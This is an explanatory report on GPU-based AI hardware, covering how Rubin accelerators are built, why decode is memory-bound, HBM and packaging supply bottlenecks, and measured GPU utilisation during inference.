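# Hardware bottlenecks in GPU-based AI: processor design, chip fabrication, cooling and storage

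## How an AI processor is built and what it does

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires running the same short calculation for millions of pixels at once. Neural networks also run the same calculations many times in parallel, and GPUs are now the most common chip for artificial intelligence. They belong to a broader category called accelerators, chips whose main job is AI arithmetic, which also includes Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. Such heavy reliance on one kind of chip raises concerns that GPUs are poorly suited to the way newer models reason and that the factories behind them cannot keep up with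 demand.

### Matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, in which every number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input. The weights form a grid, or matrix, so computing the layer means multiplying the input by that matrix. A layer with 8,192 numbers in and 8,192 out has about 67 million weights, so one pass through it takes about 67 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. When several inputs go through together, their lists form a second matrix, and computing the layer means multiplying the two matrices.

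Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which stacks dozens of near-identical layers. Each has two blocks. The feed-forward network is plain matrix multiplication of the kind just described, and it accounts for about two-thirds of a typical model's weights and arithmetic. The attention block lets each piece of text draw on the pieces before it. For every piece it computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the query with all the earlier keys, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses those proportions to average the values. In symbols, this is

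Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, d is the length of one key, and softmax is the conversion into proportions. Both products in the formula are again matrix multiplications.

None of the weighted sums in a layer depends on any other, so a chip with enough circuits can compute them all at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) has few such circuits. Its designers spend the silicon on running one sequence of varied instructions quickly, for example by guessing which way a program will branch. A GPU's designers spend it on arithmetic. NVIDIA, the largest maker, gives its current Rubin GPU 224 blocks of arithmetic circuits. Each block completes 32,768 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick on 4-bit numbers, and the clock ticks 2.38 billion times a second, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis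 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the total is

224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion ≈ 35 million billion operations per second

or 35 petaFLOPS, which matches NVIDIA's published figure. The Vera CPU that NVIDIA pairs with Rubin has 88 cores with six 128-bit arithmetic units each. On 8-bit numbers that allows at most about 8,400 multiply-and-adds per tick, against 3.7 million for the GPU, a ratio of more than 400.

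NVIDIA also advertises 50 petaFLOPS for Rubin, but that figure depends on circuitry that skips zeros in the data. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this circuitry will work well in practice, so the lower figure is safer for calculations.

### One question through a model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and software measures the error, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. For Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, Patel and Singh calculate a total of about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Seventy-two Rubin GPUs would need about 250 days for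 this at their peak 16-bit speed, and real training runs fall well short of that speed.

Inference is the use of the finished model, whose weights no longer change. Suppose someone pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks when the tenant may leave, making an input of 4,000 tokens. Inference on this input has two phases.

In prefill, the model reads all 4,000 tokens at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the input, so it does a lot of arithmetic per fetch, and the speed of that arithmetic usually determines how long prefill takes. Prefill produces the first token of the answer, along with the keys and values of all 4,000 tokens in every layer. The chip keeps these keys and values in memory as the KV cache, because it would otherwise have to recompute them for each new token.

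In decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. The newest token passes through all the layers, where its query is compared with the keys in the cache, and the model then produces the next token. That token's keys and values are added to the cache when it is processed in turn. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 such steps, which must run in sequence because each depends on the one before. At every step, the processor rereads the weights and the whole cache but does little arithmetic per byte (low arithmetic intensity), so memory speed limits how fast it can generate tokens. Operators often run prefill and decode on different servers for this reason.

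The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. LLaMA-3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token adds about 0.33 megabytes. The contract question therefore needs 1.3 GB, and an input of 128,000 tokens would need 42.9 GB, in addition to 140 GB for the weights. Older designs used far more memory for the cache. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 key-value heads in each of its 96 layers. Patel and Singh calculate that its cache would reach 618 GB at 128,000 tokens (much more text than it could accept), compared with 350 GB for its weights. Later models have smaller caches because groups of heads share keys and values. Each conversation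 still needs its own cache, so a server with a hundred users holds a hundred caches.

A reasoning model writes out lengthy intermediate reasoning before it answers, and all of that text is generated during decode. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for the contract question, decode takes about 10,500 steps instead of 500, while prefill stays the same.

### From wafer to rack

A Rubin GPU begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the GPU on a 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Over several months, machines build up the circuits layer by layer, printing each pattern with light. The factory then tests the wafer and saws it into rectangular dies. The printing machine can expose only about 26 by 33 mm at a time, which limits the size of a die. Rubin needs more circuitry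 than one die can hold, so NVIDIA uses two dies of the maximum size.

The next step, packaging, joins the two large dies to two small communication chips and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on one base. TSMC's method for this is called CoWoS. An HBM stack is a pile of memory chips with vertical wiring through it. Because the stack sits beside the processor, thousands of short wires can link the two, and data moves much faster than it could from memory elsewhere on a circuit board. Each stack in a Rubin package holds 36 GB, so the GPU has 288 GB in total.

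Two of these packages and one Vera CPU share a board, which NVIDIA calls a superchip. The CPU schedules the work, moves data and runs ordinary programs, while the GPUs do the matrix arithmetic. A compute tray holds two superchips, network cards and a power supply. Eighteen compute trays and nine trays of switch chips make up the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The switches connect every GPU to every other over links called NVLink, and software can treat the whole rack as one large accelerator. Large models have to be spread across multiple GPUs because the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each, which exceeds the memory of a single GPU.

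NVIDIA gave these specifications on its product page in November 2026:

| | Rubin GPU | Superchip | NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs / CPUs | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 72 / 36 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 35 petaFLOPS | 70 petaFLOPS | 2,520 petaFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 576 GB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM speed | 19.2 TB/s | 38.5 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink speed | 3 TB/s | 6 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| CPU memory | none | up to 1.5 TB | up to 54 TB |

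Many published descriptions of the rack give higher numbers. In June 2026, a preliminary NVIDIA datasheet still listed 22 TB/s of memory speed and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink speed per GPU. The company lowered both in September without explanation, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Chu and colleagues had written in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach 22 TB/s and that early shipments would probably be closer to 20 TB/s. Those difficulties are a likely cause of the cut in memory speed, though NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

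Nearly all the electricity that enters the rack leaves it as heat. NVIDIA puts the thermal design power, the heat the cooling system must be designed to remove, at 227 kilowatts per rack on the highest power setting. The GPUs account for up to 166 kilowatts of this, at 2,300 watts each. The trays have no fans and are cooled by liquid, which enters the rack at up to 45°C, runs through metal plates on top of the chips and carries the heat to a separate cooling loop in the building.

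Final assembly involves many firms. In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) counted hundreds of partners with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, and 150 of those partners were in Taiwan.

### Where the data sits

No single kind of memory is fast, large and cheap, so computers use several in tiers. Moving data farther also takes more energy. In Patel and Singh's figures for an older generation of chips, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

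The table uses the same example for each tier, the 42.9 GB cache of a very long LLaMA-3 70B conversation. The flash figures are approximate and come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The hard-disk figures are typical of current high-capacity drives.

| Tier | Capacity | Read speed | Time to read the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
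| On-chip memory (SRAM) | up to hundreds of MB | many TB/s | does not fit |
| HBM, one Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 2 milliseconds |
| Ordinary DRAM, one Vera CPU | up to 1.5 TB | up to 1.2 TB/s | 36 milliseconds |
| Flash, one card | about 4 TB | about 4 GB/s | 11 seconds |
| Hard disk, one drive | about 30 TB | about 0.3 GB/s | over 2 minutes |

Operators shorten the last two times by reading from many drives in parallel, but the order of the tiers stays the same. During decode, the cache has to be in HBM because the chip rereads it for every token. When the user pauses, the operator can move the cache to the CPU's memory or to flash and bring it back later instead of repeating the prefill. NVIDIA has added a tier of networked flash for this purpose. However, flash wears out with repeated writing, and Ma and Patterson consider it unsuitable for a cache that changes with every token.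 Hard disks hold data that programs read less often, such as raw training data and old copies of models. The industry calls high-capacity disks for this job nearline drives.

### Two claims about GPUs

The argument that GPUs are poorly suited to reasoning rests on decode, the stage in which a model generates its output one token at a time. Reasoning models generate many tokens, and each needs fast memory far more than the arithmetic capacity that GPUs have in abundance. Ma and Patterson call GPUs inefficient for decode for this reason and add that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Both work at Google, which makes the TPU, but they criticize both chips, so their argument gives no reason to switch from one to the other. A broader argument is that reasoning systems may also search, run programs or check their own work, and not all of these tasks reduce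 to large matrix products. Patel and Singh find that no single design is best for every workload, but they expect GPUs to remain the flexible default.

The other claim is that physical supply could slow the growth of AI computing. A rack needs dies, packages, memory and cooling, and the data centre around it needs storage, so a shortage of any one could idle the rest. HBM is the clearest current example. In an analysis that Patel and Singh cite, the International Energy Agency expects the shortage that emerged in 2025 to last until at least the end of 2027. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relayed a report that the three main makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold all their HBM capacity through 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year.

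Output is nevertheless rising fast. By the start of December 2026, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, its fastest ramp ever, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). That is more than 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM stacks a month. Suppliers can evidently sell out years ahead and still ship more than ever, so a shortage does not by itself show that growth will slow.

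## What makes an input a bottleneck

An input is a bottleneck, formally called a binding constraint, if slightly more of it would raise total output while the supply of everything else stayed the same. A sold-out supplier does not necessarily hold back production, because a shortage of another input may already be limiting output.

Development economists use the same idea to ask why a country's economy grows slowly. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* uses the term "most binding constraint" for the obstacle that a government could remove to increase growth the most, and stresses that researchers can identify it only by comparing it with other inputs. OPM's *Why do we need diagnostics?* describes this comparison in terms of shadow prices. An input's shadow price is how much output changes when the input's supply changes. An input with capacity to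 spare has a shadow price of zero, even if its market price is high.

### A worked example

Accelerators need their parts in fixed proportions. A Rubin GPU takes two large dies and eight HBM stacks (this example ignores its two small communication chips). It also needs one packaging slot, meaning a place on the CoWoS line, and then a position in a rack with enough cooling. If an accelerator counts as finished only once it is running in a rack, then

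finished accelerators = min(dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots, cooled rack positions)

where "min" means the smallest of the four numbers.

Suppose suppliers can provide 240,000 working dies, 800,000 HBM stacks, 90,000 packaging slots and 110,000 cooled rack positions in a month. These are invented round numbers. The first row of the table shows how many thousand accelerators each input would allow, and the later rows show what happens as suppliers expand one input after another.

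| | Dies | HBM | Packaging | Rack space | Output | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 90 | 110 | 90 | packaging |
| 30% more packaging | 120 | 100 | 117 | 110 | 100 | HBM |
| then 20% more HBM | 120 | 120 | 117 | 110 | 110 | rack space |
| then 20,000 more rack positions | 120 | 120 | 117 | 130 | 117 | packaging |

The 30% increase in packaging raises output by only 11%, because there is only enough HBM for 100,000 accelerators. Beyond that point, another packaging slot adds no output, while eight more HBM stacks allow one more accelerator. In the last row, packaging is the bottleneck again.

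At the start, 60,000 dies are left over each month, and a factory that made 60,000 more would only double the surplus. Surplus dies and memory can be stored and may be useful in a later month, but unused packaging slots and rack positions can't be carried over. This gives suppliers a reason to match one another's plans. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) says that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its supply of 3-nanometre wafers, since extra packaging would be useless without wafers to fill it. When suppliers plan like this, several inputs can run close to their limits together. If two of them tie for the lowest number, expanding only one does not increase output.

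The proportions are fixed for any one design, but a new design can change them. If the next accelerator needed 12 HBM stacks instead of eight, the same 800,000 stacks would be enough for only about 67,000. Memory could then become the bottleneck even if supply didn't fall.

### Lead times, prices, order books and sole suppliers

A long lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, does not limit output if the buyer orders early enough, though news reports often treat inputs with long lead times as bottlenecks. (DSCA, the US agency that manages arms sales to other countries, counts from the start of the purchasing process, so its figure also includes administrative work.) In January 2026 C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC (2026), told analysts that cloud companies had started arranging electricity for their data centres five or six years earlier and had told him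 that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. Wei had also looked into the supply of racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far. The cloud companies wanted more chips from TSMC, so they had a reason to play down their other difficulties. Still, power that a company arranged six years ago does not limit its output today. Lead times matter most when demand rises unexpectedly, because they determine how long a shortage lasts once buyers notice it.

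A high price is weak evidence too, because some parts are expensive to make. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent about $12.1 billion on HBM and $4.0 billion on packaging in 2024, out of $22 billion for all components. Yet packaging was the tighter limit at the end of that year. A price increase is more informative. Harvard's Growth Lab notes that a binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore high in price. But suppliers do not always charge as much as buyers would pay. TSMC described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", and a supplier with that policy can have a severe shortage without a matching jump in price.

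A supplier is sold out when customers have reserved everything it plans to make, but that doesn't make its product the bottleneck. In the first row of the worked example, cloud companies could have reserved all 110,000 rack positions, and 20,000 would still stand empty for lack of accelerators. Packaging in 2025 seems to have been a milder case. Wei repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out into 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that from the second quarter of 2025 the four designers used only 83–86% of capacity. Smaller designers probably took some of the rest. There were also reports that unsold stock was building up for CoWoS-S, the simpler version of the process, while CoWoS-L, which NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs need, remained in short supply. Similarly, the full order books of hard-disk makers may not mean that disks are a bottleneck.

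Dependence on one supplier is a different problem. A sole supplier with enough capacity does not reduce output until something goes wrong, but if it fails, buyers have nowhere else to go. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes about five years to adopt another manufacturer's technology and bring it to full production. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers (logic chips do the computing, unlike memory chips), yet HBM, which has three makers, was the tighter limit on accelerators in late 2025.

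### Epoch AI's study of supply in 2025

In the most detailed public attempt to find the bottleneck, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of three inputs went to the same four designers in 2025.

| Input | How Epoch AI estimated total supply | Supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Lag before shipment | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | 16 weeks | about 12% |
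| HBM | Micron's estimates of the total market | $31.6 billion | 8 weeks | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | analysts' year-end capacity figures, with steady growth in between | 580,000–625,000 wafers | 8 weeks | over 90% |

The lags account for the fact that a chip's parts are made months before the chip ships. An accelerator that shipped in January 2025 contained dies from about September 2024, so Epoch AI compared 2025's chips with the wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025. Supply is growing so fast that the choice of period makes a large difference. Purchases of $28.4 billion would be 90% of the HBM supply in the table, but 81% of the $35 billion market for calendar 2025.

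To estimate what the designers used, Epoch AI started with its own chip sales figures, which it derives from financial filings and analysts' reports. It added the chips and parts that NVIDIA and AMD had in stock, then converted the total into wafers, packaging and memory using the size and design of each chip. The conversion allows for waste, such as the dies and memory lost when packaging fails.

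Many of these quantities are uncertain, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. It set a range and a most likely value for each uncertain number, such as a wafer price, a time lag or the fraction of dies that work. The simulation then repeatedly picked a random value from each range and calculated the shares. The data explorer that Epoch AI later built on this work uses 10,000 repetitions, according to the group's *FAQ*. The published result is the median, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of outcomes. The interval reflects uncertainty about the individual numbers, but not errors caused by factors missing from the model.

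Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in its estimates. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI inferred the number of chips sold from estimated prices, a method that is least reliable when two generations of chip are on sale together. Die sizes, yields and the number of packages per wafer are also outside estimates. For inventory, Epoch AI assumed that GPUs made up the same share as they did of revenue, that raw materials were mainly HBM, and that half of all unfinished chips had not yet reached packaging. It left out inventory held for Google and Amazon, which probably makes its estimates of their shares too low.

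The group has since revised its figures to about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. It now counts a wafer when TSMC ships it, which shortens the logic lag to 10 weeks. Some outside estimates are close. For instance, Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's share of the 2025 HBM market at 69%, and the research firm TrendForce puts it at 68%.

The revision also gives quarterly figures, though these are less reliable than the annual ones. The four designers' share of CoWoS peaked at 99% in early 2025, then fell to 83% the next quarter as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025, partly because newer chips carry more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB for the older H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The study did not cover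 racks and cooling, so it does not rule them out as limits.

### What the shares prove

A high share alone does not show that an input is binding. A part that only AI accelerators use will have a share near 100% in a glut as well as in a shortage, and HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely to AI. The HBM figure also excludes any idle capacity at memory makers, because Epoch AI measured supply by the value of the market. The CoWoS figure is a share of capacity, so 99% is much better evidence of a limit, although Epoch AI warns that its estimate for that quarter is fragile.

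Purchases can also run ahead of production. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, NVIDIA still had about $1 billion of HBM from the last quarter of 2025 in storage at the end of January, or roughly 9% of that quarter's world supply. Some stock is normal because the memory must arrive before packaging starts, but the 97% share still overstates how much HBM went into chips at the time.

The case that HBM was a bottleneck therefore rests more on how buyers behaved. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that large customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Companies have little reason to finance a supplier's factory unless more of its product would help them.

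A low share shows that there is capacity to take from other buyers. The four designers accounted for 12% of advanced logic wafers, so they could have doubled their supply by taking about one in seven of the wafers that went to others, such as phone makers. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could outbid other customers instead of waiting for new factories. The share does not show how quickly they could do so, or what it would cost.

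Because of the 16-week lag, a wafer slot reassigned today produces accelerators in about four months at the earliest. The 12% figure also combines 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, whereas Rubin needs 3-nanometre (N3) wafers, which ran short in 2026 as AI came to use just under 60% of them. Chiam and colleagues calculate that phone makers would have to give up a quarter of their N3 wafers for 2026 to make room for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs would need 5.6 million HBM stacks, which were also scarce.

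Cost looks like less of an obstacle. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed reports that customers who want more than their allotted TSMC capacity may face increases of up to 25% on some costs. TSMC has not confirmed this. According to Epoch AI, logic dies made up about 13% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, so a 25% increase in their price would add only about 3% to the total. AI companies can afford that more easily than makers of cheap phones can.

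Industry sources disagreed throughout 2026 about which input was the bottleneck. In March Chiam and colleagues named wafers and said packaging was easing. In mid-2026 Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* argued that the limit was HBM, specifically how much each memory maker could sell to NVIDIA, which must certify the memory before using it. In July Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers. He welcomed competing packaging technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which is close to the formal test for a binding constraint. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, was short of wafers, packaging, optical components and circuit boards.

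Some of the disagreement is about timing, but several of these accounts could be right at once. Each company has its own allocation of each input, so the formula applies to each company separately. Suppose one designer has dies for 50,000 accelerators and packaging for 40,000, while another has dies for 30,000 and packaging for 45,000. Packaging limits the first to 40,000 and dies limit the second to 30,000, for a total of 70,000. If the second designer gave the first 10,000 of its spare packaging slots, they would make 80,000 without any new factory.

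## Why generating text leaves a GPU's arithmetic units idle

To produce a token, a processor has to read numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them, and the slower of the two sets the speed. During decode, when the model generates tokens one at a time, reading from memory is usually slower, so most of the arithmetic units are idle. This is the basis of the claim that GPUs suit reasoning models poorly.

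### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations that a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. Multiplying it by the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second, gives the number of operations per second that the memory can keep supplied. The chip cannot exceed its own peak either, so

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

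Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of speed against intensity slopes upwards and then runs flat, like one side of a roof. The corner is the balance point, where memory supplies data exactly as fast as the arithmetic units can process it. Programs below that intensity are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

For a Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists 35 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit arithmetic and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The balance point is therefore

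35,000 trillion ÷ 19.2 trillion ≈ 1,820 operations per byte

In decode, a single conversation uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte. At that intensity, the memory can supply data for about 77 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of the chip's peak. To keep the arithmetic units fully busy, about 456 conversations would have to share each reading of the weights. With the more optimistic figures of 50 petaFLOPS and 22 TB/s, the balance point would be near 2,270 operations per byte, and the number of conversations needed would be near 570.

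The weights of LLaMA-3 70B take up 35 GB at 4 bits each. Rubin takes 1.8 milliseconds to read them and only 0.004 milliseconds to do the 140 billion operations for one token. During prefill, however, one reading of the weights serves all 4,000 tokens of the contract in the earlier example, which raises the intensity to 16,000 operations per byte. The arithmetic then takes 16 milliseconds, about nine times as long as the reading.

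Operators can get some of the same benefit in decode by batching, which means running many users' conversations through the model together. Every conversation uses the same weights, so the GPU does 100 times as much arithmetic per weight read for a batch of 100 as for a single conversation.

Larger batches don't raise the arithmetic intensity of attention, because each conversation has its own KV cache. Doubling the number of users doubles both the arithmetic in the attention block and the bytes it reads. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates the intensity for 16-bit numbers. Each cached number takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 1 operation per byte. In LLaMA-3 70B, groups of eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so the intensity rises to 8. Rubin's balance point for 16-bit arithmetic is about 208, so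 attention in this model could use at most 4% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

How far attention is memory-bound depends on the model's design as well as the chip, and some newer models come much closer to the balance point. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a design called multi-head latent attention, in which 128 query heads share a single compressed cache. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) calculates that this raises the ideal intensity of attention about 15-fold compared with a model that has eight groups of heads. With 16-bit numbers, the intensity is about 240 operations per byte, slightly above Rubin's balance point. With 4-bit numbers it rises to about 970, but Rubin's balance point is also higher at that precision, roughly twice this figure.

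### The memory wall

Processor speed has grown faster than memory speed, a problem computer architects call the "memory wall". Ma and Patterson, writing in January 2026, see it as a main reason GPUs and TPUs are inefficient at decode. They report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing.

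Adding memory to make up the difference is also expensive. The price of HBM rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Ma and Patterson attribute this to taller stacks and denser chips, which are harder to manufacture and package. Ordinary DDR4 memory became 46% cheaper per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025. The price of every kind of memory jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson believe that HBM and DDR4 prices will continue to diverge in the long term. They propose several new memory designs as remedies.

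That comparison of speeds is less relevant to AI than it looks, because 64-bit numbers are mainly for scientific simulation and AI models use 16 bits or fewer. For 16-bit arithmetic, the balance point has fallen from about 295 operations per byte on NVIDIA's H100, which came out in 2022, to 208 on Rubin. Much of the recent growth in arithmetic speed has come from using shorter numbers, which also reduce the amount of data to read. A fairer measure is the number of conversations that must share the weights to keep the arithmetic units busy, which has risen from 295 for a 16-bit model on an H100 to 456 for a 4-bit model on Rubin. The gap is therefore still growing, but by about half in four years.

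Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research proposal for memory shared by several processors, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of GPU memory rose about 34-fold from NVIDIA's V100 to its GB200. Meanwhile, the number of operations per token, relative to the memory a model takes up, fell roughly tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The main cause is the mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The chip must still store all the experts.

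### How much of a GPU decode actually uses

The roofline rule gives an upper limit, and several groups have measured how close real systems come to it. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, profiled a Llama model with 70 billion 8-bit weights on four H100s. They ran 32 requests together, each with 16,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. The GPUs drew 90% of their rated power during prefill but only 34% during decode, which is consistent with most of the arithmetic circuits being idle.

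However, decode also used only 32% of the peak memory bandwidth. The roofline rule does not explain this, since under that rule a memory-bound program reads at full speed. When Adiletta and colleagues tested matrix multiplications separately, the H100 reached full bandwidth only when reading more than about 1 GB at a time, far more than a typical weight matrix. Splitting a model across several GPUs or storing its weights in fewer bits leaves each GPU even less to read at a time. The group was proposing a different chip, so it had a reason to look for weaknesses in GPUs, but other researchers have found the same shortfall.

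Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, compared four NVIDIA GPUs on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, serving one user at a time. For each combination, Chen calculated how long a decode step would take if the GPU read the weights and the cache at full speed, and then timed the real step. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,048 tokens in the cache:

| GPU | Peak bandwidth | Share reached | Bandwidth reached |
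|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 81% | 243 GB/s |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 72% | 625 GB/s |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 31% | 634 GB/s |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 27% | 905 GB/s |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but generated tokens only 4.2 times as fast. The A100 was barely faster than the L40S, which has less than half as much bandwidth.

Chen suspected delays in launching kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another to compute each layer. The CPU normally starts each kernel separately, but CUDA Graphs records the whole sequence and replays it with one command. Chen ran the test with and without it. CUDA Graphs made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which fits the explanation, since a fixed delay matters more when the reading is quick. But the H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds for a step that would take about 4 at full bandwidth, so the launch delays that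 CUDA Graphs removes account for only a little over a quarter of the original gap.

Reading less data does not always save time proportionally either. On the L4, Chen replaced the 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones, which cuts the weight data by about three-quarters. The speed-up was 3.6-fold with one software package, but only 1.4-fold and 1.05-fold with two others.

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, used the H100's built-in performance counters to look for causes. They tested four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In the main matrix multiplications, the arithmetic units ran at 92% of their peak throughput during prefill. During decode, with one to eight requests at a time, they ran at 7.9%, while the memory ran at 64%. The researchers traced the low use of the chip to several causes:

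- **Waiting for memory.** This made up 70–84% of the time that groups of threads spent stalled in these multiplications.
- **Empty rows.** The H100's 16-bit matrix instruction always processes 64 rows. In decode each request supplies one row, so a batch of eight leaves 56 rows filled with zeros. The counters include this padding, which means that even 7.9% overstates the useful arithmetic.
- **Uneven division of work.** The GPU has 132 blocks of arithmetic circuits, but NVIDIA's software splits one of the multiplications in Llama-3-8B into 96 pieces, so 36 blocks get none. On average about a fifth of the available slots in decode went unused.
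- **Launch delays.** For Llama-3-8B these come to about 30% of a decode step, a figure that the researchers calculated by assuming 5 microseconds per kernel.
- **Limited working space on the chip.** Each kernel uses so much of it that few threads can be ready to step in when others stall.

These losses can overlap. The empty rows, for example, add almost no time when the GPU is waiting for memory anyway. In attention, unlike the other steps, the software that Siavashi and colleagues tested spent more time synchronizing its own threads than waiting for data, so they expect faster memory to speed up the weight multiplications but not attention. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports a consistent result from exploratory tests on an H100, where reading 10% fewer bytes made attention only about 2% faster.

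More bandwidth alone would therefore not fix decode. NVIDIA made a similar argument about Rubin in July 2026, saying that decode depends on how well each kernel uses the memory system rather than on peak bandwidth. The measurements support this, though NVIDIA has an interest in saying it, since TechRadar reports that AMD's competing MI455X now has the higher peak, at 23.3 TB/s. Rubin lets a kernel start before the previous one has finished, which should shorten some of the gaps. None of these studies tested Rubin, but its memory is nearly six times as fast as the H100's, so any remaining delays would take up a larger share of each step.

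Unused bandwidth probably also wastes more money than unused arithmetic, since Epoch AI estimates that chip designers spend far more on HBM than on logic dies. A GPU with most of its arithmetic circuits idle can still be good value if it makes full use of its memory.

### What batching costs

The main reply to the criticism of GPUs is that operators rarely serve one user at a time. A popular service has thousands of conversations in progress, and its software can add requests to a batch or remove finished ones at every decode step. Batching greatly raises total output, but it makes each user wait longer and fills the memory.

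The table shows both effects for LLaMA-3 70B on one Rubin GPU, with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. The speeds are calculated with the GPU reading at its full 19.2 TB/s, so real speeds would be lower.

| Conversations | Tokens in each | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 36 GB | 1.9 ms | 529 | 529 |
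| 32 | 4,000 | 77 GB | 4.0 ms | 250 | 8,000 |
| 193 (memory full) | 4,000 | 288 GB | 15 ms | 67 | 12,900 |
| 5 (memory full) | 131,072 | 250 GB | 13 ms | 77 | 385 |

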